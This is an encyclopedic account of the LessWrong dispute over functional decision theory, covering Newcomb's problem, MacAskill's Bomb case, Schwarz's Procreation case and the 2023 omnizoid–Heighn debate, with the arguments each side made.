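# The LessWrong dispute over functional decision theory, 2022 to 2023

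## Functional decision theory and the course of the dispute

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of rational choice. It holds that an agent should pick the output of her decision procedure that would have the best results wherever that procedure runs, which may include the mind of someone trying to predict her. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research group, set the theory out in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). The philosophers Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), and Will MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), argued that FDT sometimes recommends acts that are plainly bad for the person who does them. A writer who goes by Heighn answered both philosophers on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, and in September 2023 debated the blogger omnizoid, who had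 called the theory crazy.

### Newcomb's problem

Much of the dispute goes back to a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already forecast the agent's choice and left. She put the million in B if and only if she expected the agent to leave A behind.

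One-boxers find the million 99 times in 100, so they average $990,000. Two-boxers find it once in 100 and average $11,000, which is 0.99 × $1,000 plus 0.01 × $1,001,000. Yet box B is already full or empty when the agent chooses, and in either case taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking B alone. The example does not need such an accurate predictor, since with these prizes one-boxers do better on average whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

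### Three theories and their formulas

MacAskill distinguishes the theories by which correlations an agent considers when evaluating an act. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent considers only the act's effects. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent considers every correlation between the act and the rest of the world. Under FDT, the agent considers the act's effects and only those other correlations that exist because something else in the world reflects the output of the agent's algorithm.

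In his formulas, S is a state the world might be in, A is an act, and U(A, S) is the utility of doing A in that state. Each theory scores A by multiplying the utility in each state by a probability and adding up the results. The theories differ only in which probability they use.

- **EDT:** Σ P(S | A) × U(A, S), where P(S | A) is the probability of S given that the agent does A. The best act is the one that, once learned of, gives the highest expected utility.
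- **CDT:** Σ P(S ∖ A) × U(A, S), where P(S ∖ A) is roughly the probability that S would come about if the agent were to choose A. The best act is the one whose causal effects are best in expectation.
- **FDT:** Σ P(S † A) × U(A, S), where P(S † A) is the probability that S would occur if the algorithm the agent is running were to output A.

MacAskill adds that he does not claim the dagger has a clear meaning. He also notes that, strictly speaking, FDT assesses the outputs of algorithms rather than acts.

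In Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent assigns a probability of 0.99 to box B being full if she one-boxes and 0.01 if she two-boxes, so she takes one box. A CDT agent assigns the same probability, p, in both cases, because her choice can't change what is already in the box. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 × p, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. She therefore takes both boxes, and because the predictor usually foresees this, she usually leaves with $1,000. An FDT agent uses the same probabilities as the EDT agent, but she does so because the predictor relied on a model of her decision procedure, and would have made a different forecast if that procedure had a different output.

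The smoking lesion, a problem due to the philosopher Brian Skyrms, brings out the difference between those grounds. In this imaginary world smoking does not cause cancer. An arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of its carriers a fatal lung cancer, which people without the lesion get only 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000. An EDT agent refrains, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion; with these stakes she refrains whenever smoking would raise her estimate of the cancer risk by more than a tenth of a percentage point. CDT and FDT agents both smoke, since their chance of cancer is the same either way. (As Yudkowsky and Soares note, some refined versions of EDT also smoke, but those versions two-box in Newcomb's problem.)

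So FDT agents one-box and smoke. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper had argued in 1978 that no rational agent could consistently do both, because the two problems look alike. In each, a background process settles whether the agent gets the million, and she then decides whether to take a sure $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the problems differ in a way that matters even by the standards of CDT. A CDT agent who could bind herself in advance would commit to one-boxing before the predictor makes a forecast, since that would make the million more likely to appear. She would refuse to commit to not smoking, since that would not affect whether she has the lesion.

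FDT disagrees with both CDT and EDT when box B is also transparent. In this variant, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher, the predictor fills B if and only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing two full boxes. A CDT agent who sees two full boxes takes both. So does an EDT agent, because she is already certain that B is full and her choice gives no further evidence about it. An FDT agent takes only B. She reasons that if her procedure responded to two full boxes by taking both, the predictor would probably have foreseen this and left B empty. Of agents disposed to take both boxes, 99 in 100 find B empty. Schwarz describes essentially the same case and agrees that people who take both boxes mostly get only $1,000, but he still considers theirs the rational choice.

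Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the transparent problem has the same structure as one from Derek Parfit, in which a traveller is dying in the desert. A driver who detects lies with 99% accuracy will take the traveller to the city, but only in return for a promise to pay $1,000 from a cash machine on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the promise. CDT and EDT agents would see no reason to pay once they were safe, so the driver, who can tell, leaves them behind. FDT agents reach the city and pay. Many people who would take both transparent boxes feel that the traveller ought to pay, and Yudkowsky and Soares take this as a reason to distrust intuitions about either case.

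### Subjunctive dependence

FDT's distinctive features all rest on the claim that a predictor's forecast depends on the agent's choice in a way that a lesion does not. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function. Their example is a pair of calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work, they will display 7336 for 6288 + 1048 even if their designs differ, so anyone who reads one display can be fairly sure of the other. Neither machine influences the other, and they need not share a history, since humans and aliens who had discovered arithmetic independently would build calculators that agree.

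Ordinary causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. A scribe in Paris who copies down a calculator's output depends on it both causally and subjunctively, because she would have written something different if the output had been different. Correlation alone does not establish subjunctive dependence. If the calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the scribe could have bought a green one without changing anything in Tokyo. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the lesion's link to smoking as a correlation of this kind, whereas they think the predictor's accurate representation of the agent is something like a twin of the agent in her head. If the representation is imperfect, the dependence is weaker but still there.

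They also give a case with an actual twin. Two people who reason identically sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000; if both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the other receives nothing. A CDT agent reasons that her choice cannot affect her twin's and that defecting earns an extra $1,000 whatever the twin does, so she defects, and so does her twin. An FDT agent asks what their shared reasoning should conclude. Since both will reach the same conclusion, she chooses between cooperation by both and defection by both, and she cooperates.

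CDT and FDT agents therefore imagine their options differently. A CDT agent imagines changing her act and whatever it causes, while holding the rest of the world fixed. An FDT agent imagines a change in the output of her decision function and in everything that subjunctively depends on it. But logic determines a function's output, so imagining a different output means supposing that something logically or mathematically impossible is true, such as 6288 + 1048 equalling a number other than 7336. Such a supposition is called a counterpossible. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason from counterpossibles, and they call this the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. They regard the difficulty as technical, while MacAskill thinks it is much more fundamental.

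The critics also differ over what the agent should imagine. In MacAskill's formula, she supposes that the algorithm she is running outputs A. In Schwarz's version, she supposes that FDT recommends A, and hence recommends it to everyone who has ever followed the theory. Both readings lead to one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz's also covers other people's choices, and one of his objections involves an agent whose father also followed FDT.

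### From the 2017 paper to the 2023 debate

The paper drew little attention on LessWrong at first. According to LessWrong's *Functional Decision Theory*, an index of posts on the subject, a member linked to the paper on 20 October 2017 and one person commented. Yudkowsky and Soares submitted it to a philosophy journal, where Schwarz, who works on decision theory, refereed it and recommended that the journal accept a resubmission with major revisions. The editors rejected it because it still had serious problems after an earlier round of revision.

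Schwarz does not normally publish his referee reports, but he published this one because the authors were well known outside academia and he wanted to explain why their theory had trouble gaining attention within it. He treated that question as separate from whether the theory is true, remarking that he is rarely convinced by arguments in papers that do get published. In his view, a publishable paper makes a significant point, is clearly written, correctly describes its place in the existing literature and supports its main claims with coherent arguments. He thought this one met only the first requirement. Among other things, he complained that it did not make clear whether FDT was a rival to CDT or a special case of it, and that it offered no method for assigning probabilities under an impossible supposition.

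MacAskill posted his critique on LessWrong on 13 September 2019. Carl Shulman had suggested it as a quick way to examine the disagreement between academic decision theorists and the forum's members, many of whom took FDT very seriously. MacAskill apologised that the post was sloppier than a philosophy paper, said he was not much of a decision theorist, and asked readers to take the post as a sign of respect for the theory's developers. The post's best-known example is Bomb, in which FDT recommends that the agent take a box she knows will burn her to death.

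In May 2020 the *Journal of Philosophy* published *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020), a thirty-page article that presents FDT as a single answer to both the counterexamples to CDT and those to EDT. MacAskill had read a version of it before writing his critique.

Heighn began defending the theory on 12 November 2021 with the post *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*. Heighn replied to Schwarz on 5 January 2022 and published a further defence on 8 February. In March Heighn added introductions to all three theories, and on 30 March published a post disputing the idea that EDT had been right all along.

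The dispute resumed on 27 August 2023, when omnizoid published an article arguing that Yudkowsky was frequently and confidently wrong, with FDT as one of the examples. Yudkowsky replied in a comment that did not address FDT. He contested what the article said about philosophical zombies (imaginary beings physically identical to humans but without consciousness) and declined to answer the rest in detail because, he said, the article had opened with personal attacks before giving any argument to support them.

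Two days after the article, omnizoid asked on LessWrong whether anyone wanted to debate FDT publicly. He and Heighn talked briefly and agreed to a short written exchange. Heighn opened it on 4 September with *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1* (2023), a response to the original article. On 11 September omnizoid replied with *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* (2023), where he described himself as "a random undergraduate who no one should defer to". On 14 September, in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3* (2023), Heighn suggested that the crux might be whether "what type of agent do I want to be?" and "what should I do here?" are the same question.

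Within the next four days, omnizoid agreed in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* (2023) that this was the core of the dispute. He listed three other disagreements: whether Schwarz's case about the father is a fair test, whether "crazy" is a reasonable word for FDT, and whether the theory draws an arbitrary line between predictors and mere statistical regularities. He said it would probably be his last post on the topic. Heighn published a closing reply, *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #5* (2023), on 18 September.

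Few people followed the exchange. The table gives each post's score, which reflects readers' votes for and against it, and its number of comments. The figures are from late March 2026, except those for omnizoid's reply, which come from the March 2025 version of LessWrong's broader *Decision theory* index.

| Post | Date | Points | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, critique | 13 September 2019 | 97 | 57 |
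| Heighn, first defence | 12 November 2021 | 21 | 221 |
| Heighn, reply to Schwarz | 5 January 2022 | 7 | 9 |
| omnizoid, call for a debate | 29 August 2023 | 14 | 31 |
| Heighn, debate post 1 | 4 September 2023 | 24 | 4 |
| omnizoid, debate post 2 | 11 September 2023 | −10 | 14 |
| Heighn, debate post 3 | 14 September 2023 | 6 | 0 |
| Heighn, debate post 5 | 18 September 2023 | 4 | 0 |

Readers were still interested in decision theory, despite the low numbers. On 13 September 2023, in the middle of the debate, Wei Dai published a short post on updateless decision theory (UDT), his own related theory, in which an agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility according to the probabilities it held before observing anything. By March 2025 the post had 218 points and 56 comments. Heighn's work had drawn its liveliest discussion two years earlier, when the first defence received 221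 comments but only 15 votes. Heighn returned to the subject on 21 August 2025, in a post that attributed many critiques of FDT to confusion about Newcomb-like problems.

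## Whether the rational act can differ from what the best kind of agent does

Critics and defenders of FDT agree that an agent can benefit from being the kind of agent who follows the theory. They also agree that the theory sometimes recommends an act that, given everything the agent can see, will only hurt her. The critics conclude that a useful disposition can lead to an irrational act. The defenders think that if the disposition is the best one to have, the act it leads to is rational.

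### Bomb

In MacAskill's example, an agent must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. Left is free but holds a live bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of the agent to predict her choice. The predictor put a bomb in Left if the simulation took Right, and otherwise left it empty. Her error rate was one in a trillion trillion (10^24). She left a note explaining that she expected the agent to take Right and so put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life, and knows that nobody will ever predict her choices again.

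CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. An FDT agent takes Left, because if her procedure had output Left, the simulation would have done the same and the predictor would have placed no bomb. MacAskill thinks this violates a principle that any plausible theory must respect, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain what each act will yield should choose the act that yields the most. Some philosophers hold that nobody should be completely certain of an empirical fact, but MacAskill answers that a similar principle could cover near-certainty.

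Whether Left looks sensible depends on whether the agent evaluates it before or after seeing the bomb. Suppose she hasn't seen anything yet and must choose between always taking Left and always taking Right. If she values her life at V dollars, always taking Left has an expected cost of V ÷ 10^24, and always taking Right costs $100. Left is better unless she values her life at more than $10^26. Once she has seen the bomb, she will die if she takes Left, and Right still costs $100.

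Nobody in the dispute contests either calculation. MacAskill explains how people who take Left come to save the money, and Heighn grants in *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) that someone who knows where the bomb is could save her life by paying. They disagree about which calculation should guide her when she faces the boxes.

The two sides would still give different advice if the bomb were replaced with a smaller penalty. One reader of MacAskill's post objected that people judge tiny risks of disaster badly, and suggested a $1,000 fine instead. The predictor could then be wrong one time in 100, and always taking Left would cost only $10 on average. But an agent who saw the fine in Left would still have to choose between losing $1,000 and losing $100.

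### Useful irrationality

Schwarz points out that decision theorists have long accepted that being irrational can be an advantage. In his version of a blackmail case, someone has committed an indiscretion that would ruin him if exposed, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible. The victim is certain that he will never be in a similar position again, so refusing would not deter anyone else. FDT recommends refusing, because blackmailers rarely approach people who refuse. Schwarz replies that the blackmailer has already approached this victim, who can no longer choose to avoid it. He admits that this is not much of an objection, since neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

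Derek Parfit described a more dramatic case in *Reasons and Persons*. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe, and will probably kill the whole family even if he does. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane. He begs the robber to kill the children, and because threats no longer work on him, the robber has little reason to stay. It was rational for the man to take the drug, even though it makes him act irrationally. Critics of FDT similarly argue that the agent in Bomb may once have had good reason to become someone who takes Left, but that taking it is still a mistake.

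In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* (2022), Schwarz applies this to one-boxing. An agent who has bound herself in advance to take one box will take it when the time comes, but she will be carrying out a plan like an automaton rather than deciding. Schwarz has some sympathy for the view that an ideally rational agent could bind herself in this way, but he denies that anyone could rationally decide to one-box with the boxes already in front of her. He suggests that theories like FDT go a step further and have the agent deliberately choose whatever successful agents are disposed to choose.

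He also describes a way to resist blackmail without giving up CDT. If the victim is so proud that he would rather be ruined alongside the blackmailer than submit, refusing has the best consequences by his own values. Blackmailers would leave him alone for the same reason they leave FDT agents alone. But this changes what the victim wants, so it leaves open what someone who only wants to avoid ruin should do.

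MacAskill proposes a more general way to keep both judgements, which he calls global CDT. It assesses acts, characters, rules and anything else separately, each by its expected effects. In a prisoner's dilemma, the right act may be to defect, even though it is better to be the sort of person who cooperates, because other people can often tell what she is like and will offer her more opportunities. He sees no contradiction in calling the act of cooperating irrational and the disposition that produces it rational, because the act and the disposition are different things.

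The position is coherent, but it has a drawback. Readers of MacAskill's post pointed out that Guaranteed Payoffs also implies that Parfit's hitchhiker should not pay the driver once he is safe in the city. Vaniver, one of those readers, gave an example with more ordinary odds. A good predictor offers a bet on a fair coin, and the player either wins $2 or loses $1. The predictor pays out only if she expects the player would have paid after losing. Players who would pay make 50 cents on average. Players who follow Guaranteed Payoffs would refuse to pay after losing, because paying then can bring them nothing, so they never collect when they win. According to global CDT, they act rationally but have the wrong character.

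### Scoring a choice by the prior

The alignment researcher Abram Demski, who commented on MacAskill's draft, thinks one should judge a choice by the prior, meaning the probabilities an agent holds before making the observations described in the problem. Bomb specifies how often the predictor errs, and by those odds people who take Left will almost certainly find the box empty. Demski compares the objection to a gambler complaining after losing a bet with trillion trillion to one odds in his favour, and Vaniver compares it to calling people foolish for boarding a plane that later crashed.

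These comparisons leave out the fact that matters most to the critics: the agent in Bomb sees the bomb while she can still pay $100. The gambler and the passengers chose before they knew the outcome and cannot take their choices back. The cases are alike only if one treats the agent's response to the bomb as part of a plan that she should judge as a whole.

Demski argues that anyone who poses a decision problem should be able to say how agents would come to be in it, and that one should judge agents by how well they deal with that whole process. If someone told an FDT agent that Left would kill her and Right would cost $100, with no predictor involved, she would take Right. In game-theoretic terms, FDT selects the best strategy for the whole game. CDT also requires the strategy to be the best from every later point in the game.

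MacAskill objected that scoring by the prior gives absurd advice about sandwiches. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado to hummus, but has now tasted both and prefers hummus. Her prior favours avocado, yet she should obviously choose hummus. Demski replied that the prior ranks policies, which are rules that assign an action to each possible observation. If her prior was 70% confident in avocado, always choosing avocado would give her the sandwich she prefers 70% of the time, while tasting both and choosing her favourite would do so every time. So even by her prior, she should choose hummus if she finds she prefers it.

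This answers the objection and shows that the disagreement is limited. When nobody predicts the agent, the best policy is usually to respond to the evidence in the ordinary way. In Bomb, the best policy may be different, because the predictor filled the boxes according to what the agent would do.

Demski also argued against MacAskill using MacAskill's own global CDT, which assesses anything by its expected effects. That includes the output an algorithm gives when its input is the sight of the bomb, and the best output may well be Left. He added that a CDT agent choosing a procedure for later problems would often choose FDT over her own theory, whereas an FDT agent would choose FDT. MacAskill can accept this, since on his view the best procedure need not always produce the right acts. Demski finds it unsatisfactory to separate the two, because he thinks the best procedures should follow the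 best policies, which should produce the best actions.

### The debate between omnizoid and Heighn

Omnizoid took much of his case from the earlier critics. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong* (2023), he said most of his section on decision theory involved quoting people who knew more about the subject, and he reproduced Bomb in full. His own addition was a more extreme version of Blackmail. Each year a blackmailer picks one person, with one chance in a googol (10^100) of picking someone who would not give in. He threatens to tell the whole world the victim's most embarrassing secrets unless the victim pays him a dollar. FDT recommends refusing, which omnizoid called "totally crazy".

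Heighn replied with a calculation like the first one in Bomb. If exposure would do $1,000,000 of damage, a disposition to refuse has an expected cost of $10^−94, and a disposition to pay costs about a dollar. But Heighn also noticed that the example does not explain why the blackmailer so rarely meets people who refuse. If he blackmails everyone, and only one person in a googol refuses, then refusing protects nobody and FDT recommends paying. Longer odds therefore strengthen the example only if the blackmailer chooses his victims by predicting what they will do.

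omnizoid introduced a case that is a stronger test of the theory. As Heighn restated it, a being who can predict people almost perfectly creates only those who will cut off their own legs once they exist. These people would rather have legs than not, but would rather exist without legs than not exist. Heighn accepts that FDT agents would cut off their legs.

In Bomb, a defender of FDT can say that an agent who burns was extraordinarily unlucky. The defender cannot say that here, because almost every FDT agent the being creates will lose her legs. Parfit's hitchhiker likewise has to pay every time the driver rescues him. But omnizoid distinguished the hitchhiker from people who owe their existence to a prediction, because the hitchhiker already exists before the driver decides and can try to be rational then.

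Omnizoid argued that FDT may be a fine account of what type of agent to be but is a terrible account of what it is wise to do. Heighn claimed that these are the same question, because nobody can do X without a decision procedure that outputs X, and anyone with such a procedure is an X-ing agent. Heighn added that the procedure also runs in the predictor's head while she considers whether to create the person, and if it outputs keeping the legs there, she will not create them. Omnizoid said this made no sense, because people make decisions only after they exist, and by then no act can reduce their chance of existing below 100%. Heighn answered that if the predictor ran the person's decision procedure, the decision did take place before the person existed.

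Heighn's argument shows that acts and dispositions come in pairs, but an act and its paired disposition can have different effects. For someone who always keeps her word, making a promise and keeping it also come as a pair, yet she may get all the benefit from making it and only lose by keeping it. To conclude that the two questions are the same, Heighn has to add that an agent chooses the output of her procedure everywhere it runs, which is the central claim of FDT. In his last post, omnizoid complained that Heighn had asserted the equivalence without argument, but he also asserts his own premise without argument. He says that people who already exist have no reason to care how likely they were to exist, which follows only if they should consider nothing but what their acts can still cause.

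A later post, *Pragmatic FDT, and predictors as game theory* (2026), suggests that the two theories are compatible because they answer different questions, and that a rational policy can include irrational decisions without contradiction. MacAskill could agree with that, but Heighn could not. Even if the theories are compatible, the agent facing the bomb still has to take one of the boxes.

### What the simulation sees

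MacAskill does not specify what the predictor showed the simulation, and Wei Dai pointed out in a comment on his post that this could change the answer. The table compares three policies, assuming the agent can see into both boxes. A mistake means the predictor does the opposite of what the simulation's choice called for.

| Policy | The simulation sees an empty Left box | The simulation sees a bomb in Left |
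|---|---|---|
| Always take Left | Pays nothing, but dies after a mistake | Pays nothing, but dies after a mistake |
| Always take Right | Pays $100 | Pays $100 |
| Take Right on seeing a bomb, otherwise Left | Pays nothing, or $100 after a mistake | Pays $100, or nothing after a mistake |

If the simulated agent sees an empty box, the third policy, taking Left on seeing an empty box and Right on seeing a bomb, is the best. An agent who follows it saves the $100 in almost every case and survives even when the predictor errs. UDT and FDT then agree with MacAskill that an agent who sees a bomb should take Right. They disagree with him only if the simulated agent sees a bomb, because an agent who would take Right on seeing a bomb will then almost always find one.

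The predictor might instead look for any forecast that will come true. A commenter on Heighn's first defence noted that an agent who follows the third policy would fulfil either forecast, since she takes Right if there is a bomb and Left if there is not. FDT then gives her a reason to take Left on seeing a bomb only if the predictor is "trigger-happy" and places a bomb whenever a forecast of Right would come true.

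A commenter on Heighn's 2025 post *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* raised a further problem with the note. An agent could decide to do the opposite of whatever the note predicts. If the predictor always left a truthful note, she would always be wrong about this agent, so truthful notes must be about as rare as her mistakes. The commenter calculated that when notes are rare but nearly always true, the best policy is to take Left if there is no note and Right if a note announces a bomb.

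MacAskill's wording therefore does not settle what FDT recommends, but it is easy to fix. In the version in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026), the agent sees the bomb through a transparent box, the prediction concerns what she would do in exactly that situation, and FDT still recommends Left.

### Whether the agent could be the simulation

If the simulation also sees a bomb, the agent cannot tell by looking whether she is the simulation. In the 2025 post, Heighn argues that MacAskill is therefore wrong to say that she takes Left knowing that she will burn. If she is the simulation, taking Left leads the predictor to leave the box empty, and nobody gets hurt. An agent disposed to take Left who sees a bomb is very probably the simulation, since a real agent with that disposition would see a bomb only if the predictor had made a mistake.

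Heighn illustrates the point with a case called Identical Rooms. A fair coin toss determines which of two identical white rooms someone wakes in, and she may take the box she finds there. After heads the box holds $10,000, and after tails it holds a $100 fine, so taking it is worth $4,950 on average. She does not know how the coin landed, so it does not help her to ask whether she should take the box if it landed tails. Heighn thinks MacAskill makes a similar mistake when he asks what the agent should do given that there is a bomb in front of her.

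One reader of Heighn's post tested this by having the predictor analyse the agent's brain instead of running a simulation. The agent would then have no particular reason to suspect that she was a simulation, but FDT would apparently still recommend Left, because the forecast would still depend on her decision procedure. The recommendation therefore does not depend on the possibility that she is a simulation, though that possibility may make it easier to accept.

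Other defenders offered a broader version of the reply. In the comments on *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, a sceptical reader objected that whatever happens to an agent is real by definition. A defender answered that seeing something happen does not prove that it is happening. To work out what an agent would do on seeing a bomb, a predictor has to work out how her procedure responds to that sight, even if no real agent ever sees it. This version does not require a simulation, but the agent has to doubt what she sees, and MacAskill can stipulate that she is certain of it. The defenders then have to fall back on Demski's claim that she should still judge her choice by the prior.

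### Indexical values

Wei Dai thought one version of the Bomb argument works, at least for human beings. Suppose the agent might be the simulation but cares only about what happens to "me, here, now". If she is the simulation, she will stop existing as soon as she chooses, so her choice makes no difference to her. If she is real, Left will kill her. She should therefore take Right. Wei Dai calls such preferences indexical. UDT cannot accommodate them, because it requires a utility function that ranks whole histories of the world without marking any person in them as "me".

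Another reader pointed out that even this selfish agent would want to commit to choosing Left before opening her eyes. Wei Dai agreed, but imagined her answering that she had not made that commitment, and that Right was the rational choice given her values. He did not know how to reply unless someone could show that those values were mistaken.

The question came up again in September 2023, when a commenter suggested that FDT agents value all their copies equally, that CDT agents care only about themselves, and that the argument over which is rational is mostly semantic. Wei Dai thought the point about values was fair. Heighn disagreed entirely, arguing that a decision theory takes its values from a utility function and has none of its own. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, for example, an FDT agent cooperates for her own benefit and need not care about her twin.

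Heighn is right about the twins, each of whom gains when both cooperate. But in Bomb, the agent who sees the bomb and takes Left gains nothing herself, whether she is real or simulated. The benefit goes to the agent who finds an empty box. The agent who sees the bomb has a reason to take Left only if she cares about that outcome as well as her own. Nothing in FDT gives her that concern, but its recommendation to take Left makes little sense to someone who lacks it.

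Wei Dai did not accept that the dispute was therefore only semantic. He thought that humans seem to have indexical values, and that how to handle them was a big open problem in decision theory. In his view, simply adopting CDT would not solve it, because people who had such values and could modify themselves would have an incentive to give up both the values and CDT.

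## Whether the theory earns more and gives definite answers

Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT mainly by arguing that its followers get more of what they want. The critics answer that this depends on which agents one compares and from what point one starts counting. They also doubt that the theory is definite enough to determine what its followers should do.

### Ways of keeping score

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, FDT agents leave with far more money on average than CDT agents. But in *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz compares agents who see the same boxes, and those who take both always leave with $1,000 more than those who take only one.

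Schwarz accepts that an agent's dispositions affect which problems she meets, and that purely selfish agents might do better over a lifetime if they followed FDT. In a January 2019 comment, he proposed instead to compare the theories by their results across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. Selfish CDT agents generally do better by that test, though he admitted he could not prove it was the right one. The test leaves out the benefit FDT agents seek by making sacrifices, so it favours CDT much as averaging over everyone favours FDT.

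In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill distinguishes six versions of the claim that FDT gets more utility. The most common version is about which theory would serve an agent best over her life. Yudkowsky and Soares say that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT. MacAskill replies that this depends on the world she lives in. If people burned FDT followers at the stake, he would hope she followed something else, and if she might carry a gene for cancer, he would hope she followed EDT. A reader objected that her decision theory can't affect whether she was born with the gene.

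In a later post, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), omnizoid makes a similar mistake by arguing that EDT agents end up healthier in the smoking lesion problem because they smoke less. That would be true only if EDT agents were less likely to have the lesion. If EDT and FDT agents have the lesion equally often, they get cancer equally often, and the EDT agents also miss out on smoking.

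CDT agents can also lose money on an offer they were free to decline. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* cites an example by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer (2021). A seller offers two closed boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. He has put $3 in each box that he predicted she would not buy, and his predictions are right 75% of the time. Since he cannot have predicted that she would buy both, she must think that at least one box has at least a 50% chance of containing the $3. A CDT agent values that box at $1.50 or more and buys it. But the boxes people buy contain the money only 25% of the time, so she gets back 75 cents on average for her dollar, and an FDT agent would buy neither box.

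### Procreation

Schwarz also devised a case where he sees no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better. A man is deciding whether to have a child, which he knows would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, there is a significant chance the man would not exist. He highly values existing, even miserably, so Schwarz concludes that FDT tells him to have the child.

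Suppose that not existing is worth 0 to him, a miserable life 1 and a happy life 10, and that he would have a 5% chance of existing if FDT recommended against having children. Having the child then scores 1, and not having one scores 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so FDT recommends having it. CDT takes his existence as given, so it compares 1 with 10 and recommends against. FDT would also recommend against if the 5% chance were instead above 10%. If a miserable life were worth 8, the chance would have to be above 80%, so Schwarz's conclusion would hold even with a much weaker link between him and his father.

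Heighn objected that the case is unfair because it fixes the father's theory. An FDT agent's choice is then linked to his father's, while a CDT agent's is not, so the two face different problems. Heighn proposed one variant in which the father followed CDT and another, called Procreation*, in which the father followed whatever theory his son follows. Heighn thinks FDT wins in both. The table gives the son's average result, assuming that an FDT father has a child and a CDT father has one only 5% of the time.

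| Father's theory | Son follows FDT | Son follows CDT |
|---|---|---|
| FDT (Schwarz's case) | 1 | 10 |
| CDT | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Same as the son's (Procreation*) | 1 | 0.5 |

FDT does better than CDT only in Procreation*. Heighn says that when the father follows CDT, FDT sons live happily and CDT sons don't exist. But the father behaves the same way whichever theory his son will follow, so both sons are equally unlikely to exist, and either will be happy if he does. Families that follow FDT do better than those that follow CDT, but that comparison changes the father along with the son. It doesn't show that a man with a particular father would gain by following FDT.

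omnizoid replied that the choice is simply whether to have a child, and that people who take his advice are happy while people who take Heighn's are miserable. For two sons with the same father, he is right.

It is less clear that FDT gives the advice Schwarz attributes to it. A commenter on his post pointed out in October 2022 that the father's existence did not depend on his choice, so he lacked the son's reason for having a child. To give him that reason, one would have to add a grandfather who followed FDT, and then a great-grandfather to give the grandfather the same reason. Another commenter had noticed this regress in 2019. Some man in the family must have had a child for another reason, so his choice was a different one.

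Schwarz answered that he had written only that the son has reason to believe his father faced the same choice. He was willing to be corrected, but wanted to see FDT properly applied to the case. That would require a rule for when two slightly different situations count as the same problem, and FDT does not have one.

### Fair problems

Heighn's objection also depends on what counts as a fair problem. Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what she does, or would do, in that dilemma. They say FDT appears to do at least as well as its rivals in all such problems. The definition rules out some of omnizoid's examples from 2023, such as roving bands who beat up followers of FDT, because the victims could not escape by choosing differently.

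In a subtler example from his 2026 post, a predictor gives a million dollars to people who would two-box in Newcomb's problem and nothing to people who would one-box. He says Newcomb's problem is unfair in exactly the same way. But this predictor rewards choices, and an FDT agent who knew about the scheme would take the reward into account. If she expected never to face Newcomb's problem itself, she would become a two-boxer and collect the million.

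Schwarz objects that the definition does not explain what "depends" means. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do best. Supporters of CDT will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. Some reading may make FDT do best in many fair problems, but Schwarz thinks one would have to tailor it to FDT. MacAskill similarly complains that the theories differ on how to calculate expected utility, so supporters of each can claim that theirs gets the most.

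Schwarz and a reader worked out an example in 2020 that shows how much depends on this. On Monday Alice gives Fred $20. On Friday she asks for $9 back, and convinces him that she would have given him only $10 if FDT had recommended refusing. She does not need to know which theory Fred follows. If he follows FDT, he hands over the $9 because he prefers ending up with $11 to ending up with $10, and if he follows CDT, he keeps the $20. The reader considered this fair, because Alice treats everyone alike. A defender of FDT could object that a CDT follower benefits from the output of a theory he does not use. As in Procreation, the two sides would have to agree on what the outcome depends on before they could agree on whether the comparison is fair.

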